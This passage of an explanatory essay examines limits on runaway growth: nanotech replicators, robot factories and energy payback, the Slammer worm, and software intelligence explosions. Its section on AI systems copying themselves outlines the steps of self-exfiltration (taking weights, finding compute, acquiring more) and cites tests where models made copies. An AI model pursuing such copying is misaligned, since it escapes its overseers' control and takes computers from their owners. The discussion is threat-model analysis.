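The paper also calculates that, to hold a population of replicators constant, the defending machines' total mass must be at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time it takes to destroy a replicator and divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If finding and destroying a replicator takes ten seconds and copying takes 100, holding the population at 50 million tonnes would require 5 million tonnes of defenders, already spread around the world. Seventeen minutes earlier, 5,000 tonnes would have been enough. Early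 detection is therefore very valuable, but only if the defences are already built and can respond within minutes.

In Freitas's most ambitious defence, 10^21 microscopic machines would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this defence would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators in the same paper are less efficient than green plants. If the attackers' technology is immature, the defenders' probably is too. This criticism seems decisive against Freitas's reassurance, but it doesn't affect his physics.

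### Dust, plankton and lichens

In the airborne version, which Freitas calls gray dust, the replicators float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He estimates they could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Again ignoring the time needed to spread, the descendants of one replicator would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days. Three and a half hours later, their combined cross-section would equal Earth's surface area. They would then start to shade one another, and exponential growth would stop.

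This limit comes from the finite flow of sunlight, and it stops growth when the dust has used less than 1% of the carbon in the atmosphere. But by then the dust has taken most of the sunlight, which plants also need.

In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) called airborne replicators an "amazingly virulent threat". He also doubted that anyone could build them, since most nanotechnology designs need elements other than carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Those four elements make up 91% of one of the three designs Freitas lists, but less than 40% of the other two. Freitas's remedy is a fleet of machines that sweeps the whole atmosphere with a fine net. Finney wasn't convinced, because any replicators the net missed could start the process again.

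Two other versions would multiply elsewhere before attacking life on land. "Gray plankton" would feed on methane stored under the seabed, which holds at least ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. "Gray lichens" would build themselves from rock using sunlight, and would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Freitas thinks the highest near-term risk may come from a simpler replicator that eats a single uniform material, such as road asphalt or tyre rubber.

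### Replication in the wild as a design choice

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody needs free-living replicators. According to the Foresight Institute's announcement of the paper, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they argue that productive nanomachines don't have to move around, live off natural resources or mutate. The machines could sit in fixed positions inside a *nanofactory*, like robots on an assembly line, and would do nothing if someone took them out.

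Nanofactories could still multiply. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes one that should be able to duplicate itself. An earlier design by Drexler would make about a kilogram of product an hour, according to Freitas and Merkle, but only from a prepared solution of small organic molecules. The limiting input is then the solution, and the people who supply it can stop the growth by shutting it off.

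Freitas and Merkle describe other ways to get the same result. A replicator might need an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or it might store no instructions and need each step broadcast to it. Guidelines they helped draft for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, prohibit artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Dependence on outside help needn't reduce output much. By a formula that Freitas and Merkle cite, a system that makes 90% of what it needs can still turn each kilogram of supplied parts into ten kilograms of product.

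This is a good answer to the fear of an accident. A machine that can forage for itself and digest any living thing is far harder to design than one that takes in a prepared solution, and Freitas also thinks one is highly unlikely to arise by accident. The argument doesn't address someone building such a machine on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accept that this is possible, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and want governments to prohibit it. They consider other nanotechnology weapons a bigger problem, because those would be easier to build and more likely to attract money.

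### How far the technology has got

Nobody can yet build any of these machines. They would require what Drexler later called *atomically precise manufacturing*, in which arrays of nanoscale devices guide the motion of reactive molecules (Open Philanthropy, 2015). The recent experiments closest to his idea come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

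A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a surface, and researchers often don't know exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed setup, in which the probe ends in a flat silicon crystal and tall molecules standing on the surface below act as the needles. Each molecule can image the crystal and react with it. The team used these molecules to pull chosen hydrogen atoms off the crystal without applying a voltage, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

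The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms on silicon two at a time, at 4 kelvin. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. They also made four-atom chains by adding a second pair on top of the first. They succeeded 84–97% of the time, depending on the step.

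Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on bare silicon, where it deposited its carbon in only 54% of attempts. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon, which turned it into a tool for removing silicon atoms. The tool worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

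Eighteen carbon atoms are still far short of a replicator of 70 million. Even if each step were 97% reliable, only about one attempt in twenty would get through a hundred steps without an error. Blue and colleagues can remove some stray atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. The process is also slow, because each carbon pair uses up a molecule and the researchers take a new image every time they move the probe closer, whereas Freitas's 100 seconds assumes about a million placements a second. Most importantly, the microscope doesn't make any part of another microscope.

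### What the limits would leave

If someone built replicators that eat living things, waste heat would end their exponential growth within hours, while more than 99.99% of the biosphere was still uneaten. The first three premises of the argument for a short runaway therefore hold up very well here. But the heat limit would only slow the replicators, which could keep eating at a steady rate until they ran out of carbon or fuel, within days or weeks by the corrected figures. The limit would matter only if people had defences ready to use in that time, and even then it might come too late against replicators built to kill.

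Such a runaway would leave very little that a later economy could use. Freitas expects living matter stripped of its carbon to become "lifeless chemical sludge", and the replicators would be machines for digesting a biosphere that no longer existed. By contrast, if the owners of nanofactories ended a boom by cutting off the feedstock, the factories would stop multiplying but would still work, and the owners could later use them to make other things.

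## Robot factories that build more robot factories

Ordinary factories can already make almost everything that goes into a factory. Steelworks and machine shops supply each other, and together they produce the cranes, lorries and generators that both rely on. But factories still need people to run them. If robots and AI could do all of that work, the world's factories together would be a replicator, even without nanotechnology. The very fast growth in physical production that might follow is called an *industrial explosion*.

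Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note that they call rough, describes how robot factories could build more robot factories. They expect this to start after AI has taken over most mental work, and they divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and giving advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years.

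In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole set could reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than rats, so builders would have a reason to keep shrinking their machines.

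### A first doubling in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. One compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (mistakenly written as billions in the note), so they take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night, under better management, would cut this to a year or less.

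The other estimate starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and robots that multiplied quickly would need new ones. Including the cost of new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI management lowers it to about one year.

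These figures are very rough. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high. Those industries had human workers, but they could also get materials and machines from a much larger economy.

### Doublings that speed up

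If robots become cheaper as factories make more of them, each doubling should take less time than the one before. The relation between cost and accumulated production is called an *experience curve*. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, production in the chemical industry had to double between one and ten times to halve the cost. For the economy as a whole, it had to double three times. They found no trustworthy data on robots and guess that halving their cost would take between one and five doublings.

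Halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate, because the same resources make twice as many robots. Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double the first time, and the cost halves every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 21% less time than the last, so any number of doublings would take less than five years in total. Something must eventually limit this acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a maximum speed, noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

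They also estimate a carrying capacity for robots. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5% of that ran humanoid robots using 100 watts each, as much as a human body, it could support 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 for every person alive. When they wrote, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever come off a production line, so reaching that limit would take 30 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is 30 years. If every three doublings halve the cost, and the doubling time falls to a minimum of six weeks, it takes less than seven years.

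If each robot used a kilowatt, growth would reach the ceiling only 3.3 doublings sooner. The speed of growth is more doubtful. In their middle case, Davidson and Hadshar calculate that scaling up robot production by nine orders of magnitude would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. But robots need electricity, steel and machine tools, and those industries are already enormous. World energy use can grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it reaches 5% of sunlight. If three doublings halve the cost there too, nine cut it to an eighth, and the doubling time falls from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of equipment could slow the robots' growth, but they leave this out of the calculation.

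### The von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts with those other kinds of equipment. His series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) grew out of a project that Karnofsky began. The series relies on *input-output tables*, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of goods.

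Binder uses the American tables, which cover 398 sectors, and adds data on how much equipment each sector holds and how fast that equipment wears out. These let him calculate the *von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

For a single industry the calculation is simple. Let *a* be the share of output that goes on materials, *d* the share that replaces worn-out machines, and *k* the value of the machines needed to produce a dollar of output a year. The growth rate is

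g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose an industry makes $100 of goods a year with $60 of machines. If it spends $50 on materials and $10 on replacements, it has $40 left for new machines. It therefore grows at 40/60, or 0.67 a year, and its doubling time is 0.69/0.67, or about a year.

With 398 sectors, *a*, *d* and *k* become large grids of numbers, and Binder solves for the mix in which every sector can grow at the same rate. No other mix can sustain faster growth. In this mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in today's economy, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 4.7%. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2%.

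The table gives Binder's results as he adds each complication to the calculation. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" means they run every hour of every week, which no real plant could manage. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

| Included so far | Emergency: rate per year | Doubling time | Non-stop: rate per year | Doubling time |
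|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on growth, because most of the economy's resources go into factories and heavy equipment, which it would need even if labour were free. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, but the economy would still double every 18 months.

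In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. This agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but the two aren't independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and their value.

These tables record real purchases and equipment, and Binder got similar rates for most of the other rich countries he checked. He extrapolates by assuming that robots can do every job and that each industry could keep its present methods while machinery's share of the economy grew sixteenfold.

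### Poorer ores, less oil

A growing economy has to use worse deposits. Copper is the bulk metal that worries Binder most. The average ore mined contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper and would need 3.3 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. At around 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

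Even so, mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment. Binder estimates that worse metal ores would reduce the growth rate by just 0.02 a year. His estimate covers only the first few doublings, up to an economy ten times today's size.

Oil is a much tighter limit. People have already used about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion are left. Binder attributes 500 billion of the barrels already used to constructing the buildings and machines that now exist. Building three more sets would use up the remaining oil, which seems to be why he says in one place that oil could support a fourfold expansion. But the economy also burns oil while it builds. Including that oil, he estimates that one more set would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so oil would run out between the first doubling and the second. Gas would last for about three doublings. There is enough coal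 for many more, but Binder thinks burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

So the economy would have to run on electricity from other sources, which would slow its growth. At emergency hours, before any delays, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs projected for 2030. He accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough.

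His summary seems to understate this. The third row of the table is supposed to include the switch away from fossil fuels, but it allows only for doubling the equipment used in mining and drilling, which gives 0.70. If the rate instead starts at 0.45–0.50 and delays reduce it in the same proportion as before, it falls to about 0.4 a year, or a doubling every 21 months, before any increase in consumption. A mix of power sources might do better than either extreme, and cheaper batteries would narrow the gap.

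### The first doubling is the slowest

All these rates are for an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers how long the shift would take if people's consumption never fell below today's level. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they are such a small part of the current economy. Energy would take longer, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

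With emergency working hours and no construction delays, energy production first doubles after 2.4 years. Realistic delays and savings raise this to four to five years. In one middle case, with half of output saved and a six-month delay before new equipment starts work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3. Stripping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because the largest surplus is in housing, which is of little use to a factory.

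This makes the first stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account look too optimistic. If free labour at today's working hours needs more than seven years to multiply energy production by eight, better-directed human workers are unlikely to raise physical output tenfold within a few years, because they would soon run out of machines and power. Davidson and Hadshar also treat top firms as three times as productive as the average firm. In the third part of his series, Binder cites American data in which a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

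### Older factories reproduced faster

Technological progress has reduced how fast industry could copy itself if labour were free. Binder applied his method to American tables going back to 1947 and found that this growth rate had more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be a better choice than one with five workers and far more machinery.

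He therefore uses a computer to pick the cheapest method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare across the decades. He also leaves out offices and other things factories need only because people work there, assumes better management, and allows for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Equipment built to last thirty years makes little sense in an economy that doubles annually, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the equipment wore out.

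With all these changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing the offices and least sure how far equipment could be simplified. He didn't recalculate how scarcer ores and fuel would affect these methods either.

An engineer who commented on the post thinks smaller machines would save the most time. He estimates that machines a fifth as large would run about five times as fast, and that combining this with non-stop working and simpler equipment could cut the doubling time to five weeks. His estimate is rough, but it is broadly consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's third stage.

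### Energy payback

Binder then drops the restriction to existing technology and asks how fast the energy supply could grow. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel or power station is how long it takes to produce the energy that was needed to build it. Call this time T. If a solar farm puts all its power into building more solar farms, it produces enough for one copy in time T, and each copy can help as soon as it is finished. The growth rate can't be higher than

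g = 1 / T

A system that uses all its power to expand grows at a rate of one divided by its energy payback time. Suppose each new watt of capacity takes E joules to build. A system that produces P watts then adds P/E watts of capacity every second, so it grows at a rate of 1/E per second. Each new watt of capacity produces one joule per second, so it takes E seconds to produce the energy used to build it, which is the payback time.

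Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so using only their own output, they could double every eight months at best. An economy that depends on them can't grow faster than they do for long unless it keeps finding ways to use less energy.

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder instead proposes a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that turns light into electricity. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. It would last a year, and by his figures it would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system would take 10.4 days, and cables, pylons and other electrical equipment account for nearly two-thirds of that time.

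If building the factories took no energy, the system could double every week. But factories do take energy to build, and fast growth makes this cost heavier, because the average machine is younger and has had less time to spread the cost over its products. Binder handles this by making the payback time depend on the growth rate:

1 / g = T + g × S

S measures how much energy goes into the factories. For this design T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared, which gives growth of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days after allowing for the time needed to make materials and build the plants. Across his four designs, it ranges from about ten days to a month, even if materials wait up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain. With factories as heavy as today's, the same design would double in 32 days.

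The evidence for this is uneven. The energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium or plastic is well known, and perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. But nobody has built the complete system. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year. Binder also used an AI model to estimate the size of the factories.

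Even if the design works, the limit applies only to energy. Binder calculates that, ignoring delays, the whole economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year if everything else were made by present methods. If energy were free, the rate would rise to about 1.5, which means doubling every five and a half months. To double every two weeks, the economy would also need new ways of making steel, machine tools and everything else that goes into a factory.

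### Covering the land with panels

Binder compares the materials for this system with the *reserves* of each element, the known deposits that miners could profitably extract today. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts. The world now uses about 18 TW. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Element | Needed for 1 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at | Doublings from 18 TW |
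|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 61 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 90.8 | 6.3 | 69 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, run short before the second doubling is complete. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible.

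He also claims that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. This seems inconsistent with his own numbers. Copper reserves run out when the panels cover less than a fifth of the land, and the 1,500 million tonnes he lists as resources run out before they cover a third. His claim holds only if miners can also extract most of the copper that geologists expect to exist but haven't yet found. The better answer is that aluminium can replace copper in wires. Aluminium wires with about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of copper ones can carry the same current and weigh half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

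The final limit is space. At a sunny site, the ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and the solar panels would deliver about 40. Panels covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6 PW, less than the 10 PW that Davidson and Hadshar's 10^14 robots would need. The 6 PW estimate is a little high because it treats even Antarctica as a sunny site.

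Going from 18 TW to 6 PW is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings. Panels would cover all the land in about eight years with a doubling every year, or in about four months with a doubling every two weeks. Dark panels over that whole area would also warm the planet by roughly five degrees, according to the formula in the section on sunlight and heat.

The speed of doubling also affects how long people have to respond to shortages. At one doubling a year, the caesium lasts 21 months, which might be long enough to develop a different panel. At one every two weeks, it lasts 25 days. People could prepare for a shortage they foresaw, but one they didn't foresee would stop the expansion before they had time to respond. The comparison with reserves also leaves out how quickly anyone could open the mines. The equipment would be a poor inheritance because it lasts only a year, so keeping 6 PW running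 would mean recycling and rebuilding all of it annually.

### Chips and construction time

Binder admits that robots, vehicles and computer chips are harder to analyse than solar panels, because their supply chains are longer and more of the difficulty is in precise manufacturing. For example, the best switches for the power converters in his own design would use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles within weeks. He uses ordinary silicon instead, which makes the converter heavier.

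Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck for annual doublings, because they are a small part of the economy's equipment and owners can start more chip plants earlier if the plants take a long time to build. This argument is persuasive for an economy already growing steadily, but much less so for the first few doublings, when the whole expansion could depend on a few very complicated machines for printing advanced chips. Binder says he hasn't examined this in detail. Growth economists make a similar point about tasks that hold back all the others.

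Construction time matters more the faster everything else goes. Binder illustrates this with a formula for an economy that would grow at rate r if new equipment worked immediately, but has to wait a time L for it:

g = r × e^(−g × L)

If L is half a year and r is 0.8 a year, actual growth is 0.59 a year. Making the equipment ten times as productive raises r to 8 but only about quadruples growth, to 2.4. Beyond that point, better machines help very little unless builders also work faster.

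His estimates for solar power assume that robots can build most factories in two to three weeks. His best example of current practice is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build. In a six-month project, the average piece of equipment waits about three months before it is useful. Adding that delay to the formula would lengthen the 13-day doubling time to about seven weeks. The formula is crude because it applies the same delay to panels and factories, but the result suggests that the fastest figures depend on a tenfold increase in construction speed that nobody has demonstrated.

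### Whether people would choose it

An economy can reinvest everything only if its owners want more factories instead of more goods for themselves. Binder finds that moderate consumption wouldn't slow growth much. If people saved only 20% of output and construction caused no delays, energy production would still double in under six years.

Regulation could slow growth much further. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. In an example from his series, two countries start out equal and could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first has more than twice the output of the second. That gives a country a strong reason not to hold back alone, especially if it fears its rival's army, but it doesn't rule out an agreement among several countries to hold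 back together.

Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables don't cover what owners or governments would decide, and Binder himself says that predictions of slow growth may prove correct if full automation never happens.

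A shortage of land could force people to decide whether to stop the growth. If the economy doubled every two weeks, its solar panels would go from covering an eighth of the land to covering all of it in six weeks, replacing farms, forests and cities. If people are still in control, they would probably stop it well before then, and would give up only a few doublings by doing so.

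## Software that improves itself or copies itself

Robot factories would need about a year to copy themselves, because mining, steelmaking and construction are slow. A program can copy itself in a fraction of a second if a suitable computer already exists, so its spread is limited by the supply of computers or by the network between them. Computer worms have already gone through a full cycle of copying and saturation. Better software can get more work out of each computer, and if AI writes that software, the improvements could become a runaway process of their own. Nobody has yet seen AI progress keep accelerating without more hardware or more people, and the evidence on whether it could is very uncertain.

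### The Slammer worm

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a 376-byte program that began to spread on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute.

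That speed follows roughly from how the worm spread. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and at least 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one random probe in 57,000 would reach one. Early on, the average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second, so it would infect a new machine every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds.

The Slammer worm ran short of bandwidth before it ran out of machines to infect, which slowed its spread. Infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, logistic growth from a single machine would have reached 90% of the 75,000 vulnerable machines in under three minutes, but the worm took up to ten. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes new copies competing with older ones for bandwidth, and some networks shutting down under the load. After about three minutes, the worm was sending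 55 million probes a second in total, whereas 75,000 machines each probing at the early rate would have sent 300 million.

Moore and his colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because a mistake in the worm's random number generator hid some copies from their monitors. An earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines. A faster replicator doesn't necessarily reach a larger population, because the maximum depends on how many machines have the flaw it exploits.

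Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. It had no instructions to do damage, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and put some cash machines out of action. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped probing once it had infected everything, and stayed dormant on 75,000 machines for later use. Its author would then have gained a lasting asset from ten minutes of growth.

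### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system would need to take more steps to spread in this way. It would have to get hold of its own *weights* (the numbers that store what a model has learned), find a powerful enough computer, start a copy there, and then buy or steal more computing power. In tests, AI models have generally managed many of these steps, and some have produced a working copy on another machine when researchers put the weights and the machine within reach. That is much easier than growing a population of copies on computers whose owners want them back.

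AI models are also far larger than worms. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, Slammer could send a copy of itself in about 30 microseconds, while a one-terabyte model would need 22 hours. The model could also run only on expensive hardware. Computer owners would have more time to notice the copying than they did in 2003, although a model with access to a data centre's internal network could copy itself much faster.

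Available computing power limits the number of copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as

copies = A × K / c

K is the computing power available for running AI, A is the efficiency of the software, and c is the effective computing power one copy needs. Suppose a rogue system controls 8,000 chips and each copy needs eight. It can run at most 1,000 copies, however quickly it makes them. Even if it took over every AI chip in the world, the number of copies could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless its software improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this supply multiplies by about 3.3 a year, which would let the number of copies double about every seven months.

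### Returns to software research

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If programmers halve the computation a task needs, their chips can do the task twice as often, as if they had bought twice as many chips. A *software intelligence explosion* is fast and accelerating AI progress in which all the growth in effective compute comes from software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines it as happening with a constant amount of hardware.

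Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software lets more of them run on the same chips, and they produce still better software. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on the *returns to research*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 1.2, doubling the cumulative effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2). The next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are now 2.3 times as many AI researchers to do it, so they finish sooner. If r is 0.8, there are only 1.7 times as many researchers for twice the work, so they take longer. In general, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

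The table applies this formula to 43 doublings, which is Forethought's early estimate of how far software could improve.

| Returns to research (r) | Time per doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 43 doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 760 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.6 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 19 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 months |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 3.4 months |

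A small difference in r therefore separates a runaway that ends within a year from progress that takes centuries. The calculation assumes r stays constant and nothing causes delays. In practice, training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI might shorten that, and companies can make some improvements without training a model from scratch. Forethought puts the theoretical top speed of progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day.

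Estimates of r fall on both sides of one, so on this evidence nobody can say with confidence whether software progress would accelerate. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It also lists earlier central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models.

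Davidson and Houlden nevertheless think a software intelligence explosion will probably be substantial. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, they estimate about a 60% chance that it compresses more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years of progress into that time.

### How much room is left

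The size of a software runaway depends on how far software can improve, and hardware could make the runaway larger. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how much each source of growth could still add to effective compute.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | 43 |
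| Better chip technology | about 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using sunlight that reaches Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | 30 |

The software figure is based on a comparison with human learning. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that a future AI model will need 10^29 to train, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement if each operation is equally useful. They then add four to twelve more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and 13 is the midpoint.

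The chip figure has a firmer basis. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10^19 if each operation erases ten bits. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, but only about two are possible with the present kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

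The figure for chips on Earth is the product of two possible increases: a hundredfold in AI's share of electricity and, through solar power, 3,000-fold in the economy's energy supply. Davidson and his colleagues put AI's present share at 0.1–0.3%. Nachtrieb and Smith put it at 1.5%, which is about the share Davidson and his colleagues give for all data centres. If Nachtrieb and Smith are right, the total increase shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about four. Using that much sunlight would also warm the planet considerably, as the earlier calculations on waste heat show.

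These estimates are very rough, and the note describes its methods and conclusions as tentative. A month later, Forethought lowered the software figure to about 12.

If progress accelerates, though, uncertainty about the limit has little effect on how long the runaway lasts. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a month, raising the limit from 9 to 17 orders of magnitude adds about a week, or about a month if every doubling takes at least a day. The higher limit makes the final effective compute 100 million times as large. The argument that runaways are short is therefore even stronger for accelerating growth than for exponential growth.

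Growth in effective compute overstates the change in what AI can do. Forethought estimates that, if recent trends continue, software improvements that raised effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude would amount to about four jumps the size of the one from the language model GPT-3 to its successor GPT-4.

Hardware would take longer to respond, because putting new designs into production takes many months and building chip factories takes years. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a rapid software runaway would slow after about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings, and that better and more numerous chips would then drive growth, slowly at first. The improved software would help design the hardware for this next stage.

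### Compute as the limiting input

The calculation with r assumes that more AI researchers always produce proportionally more research effort. But AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software-only runaway the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

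Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, each set to 1 at the start. The *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises Y from 1 to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace of progress.

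The next table does the same calculation for other elasticities.
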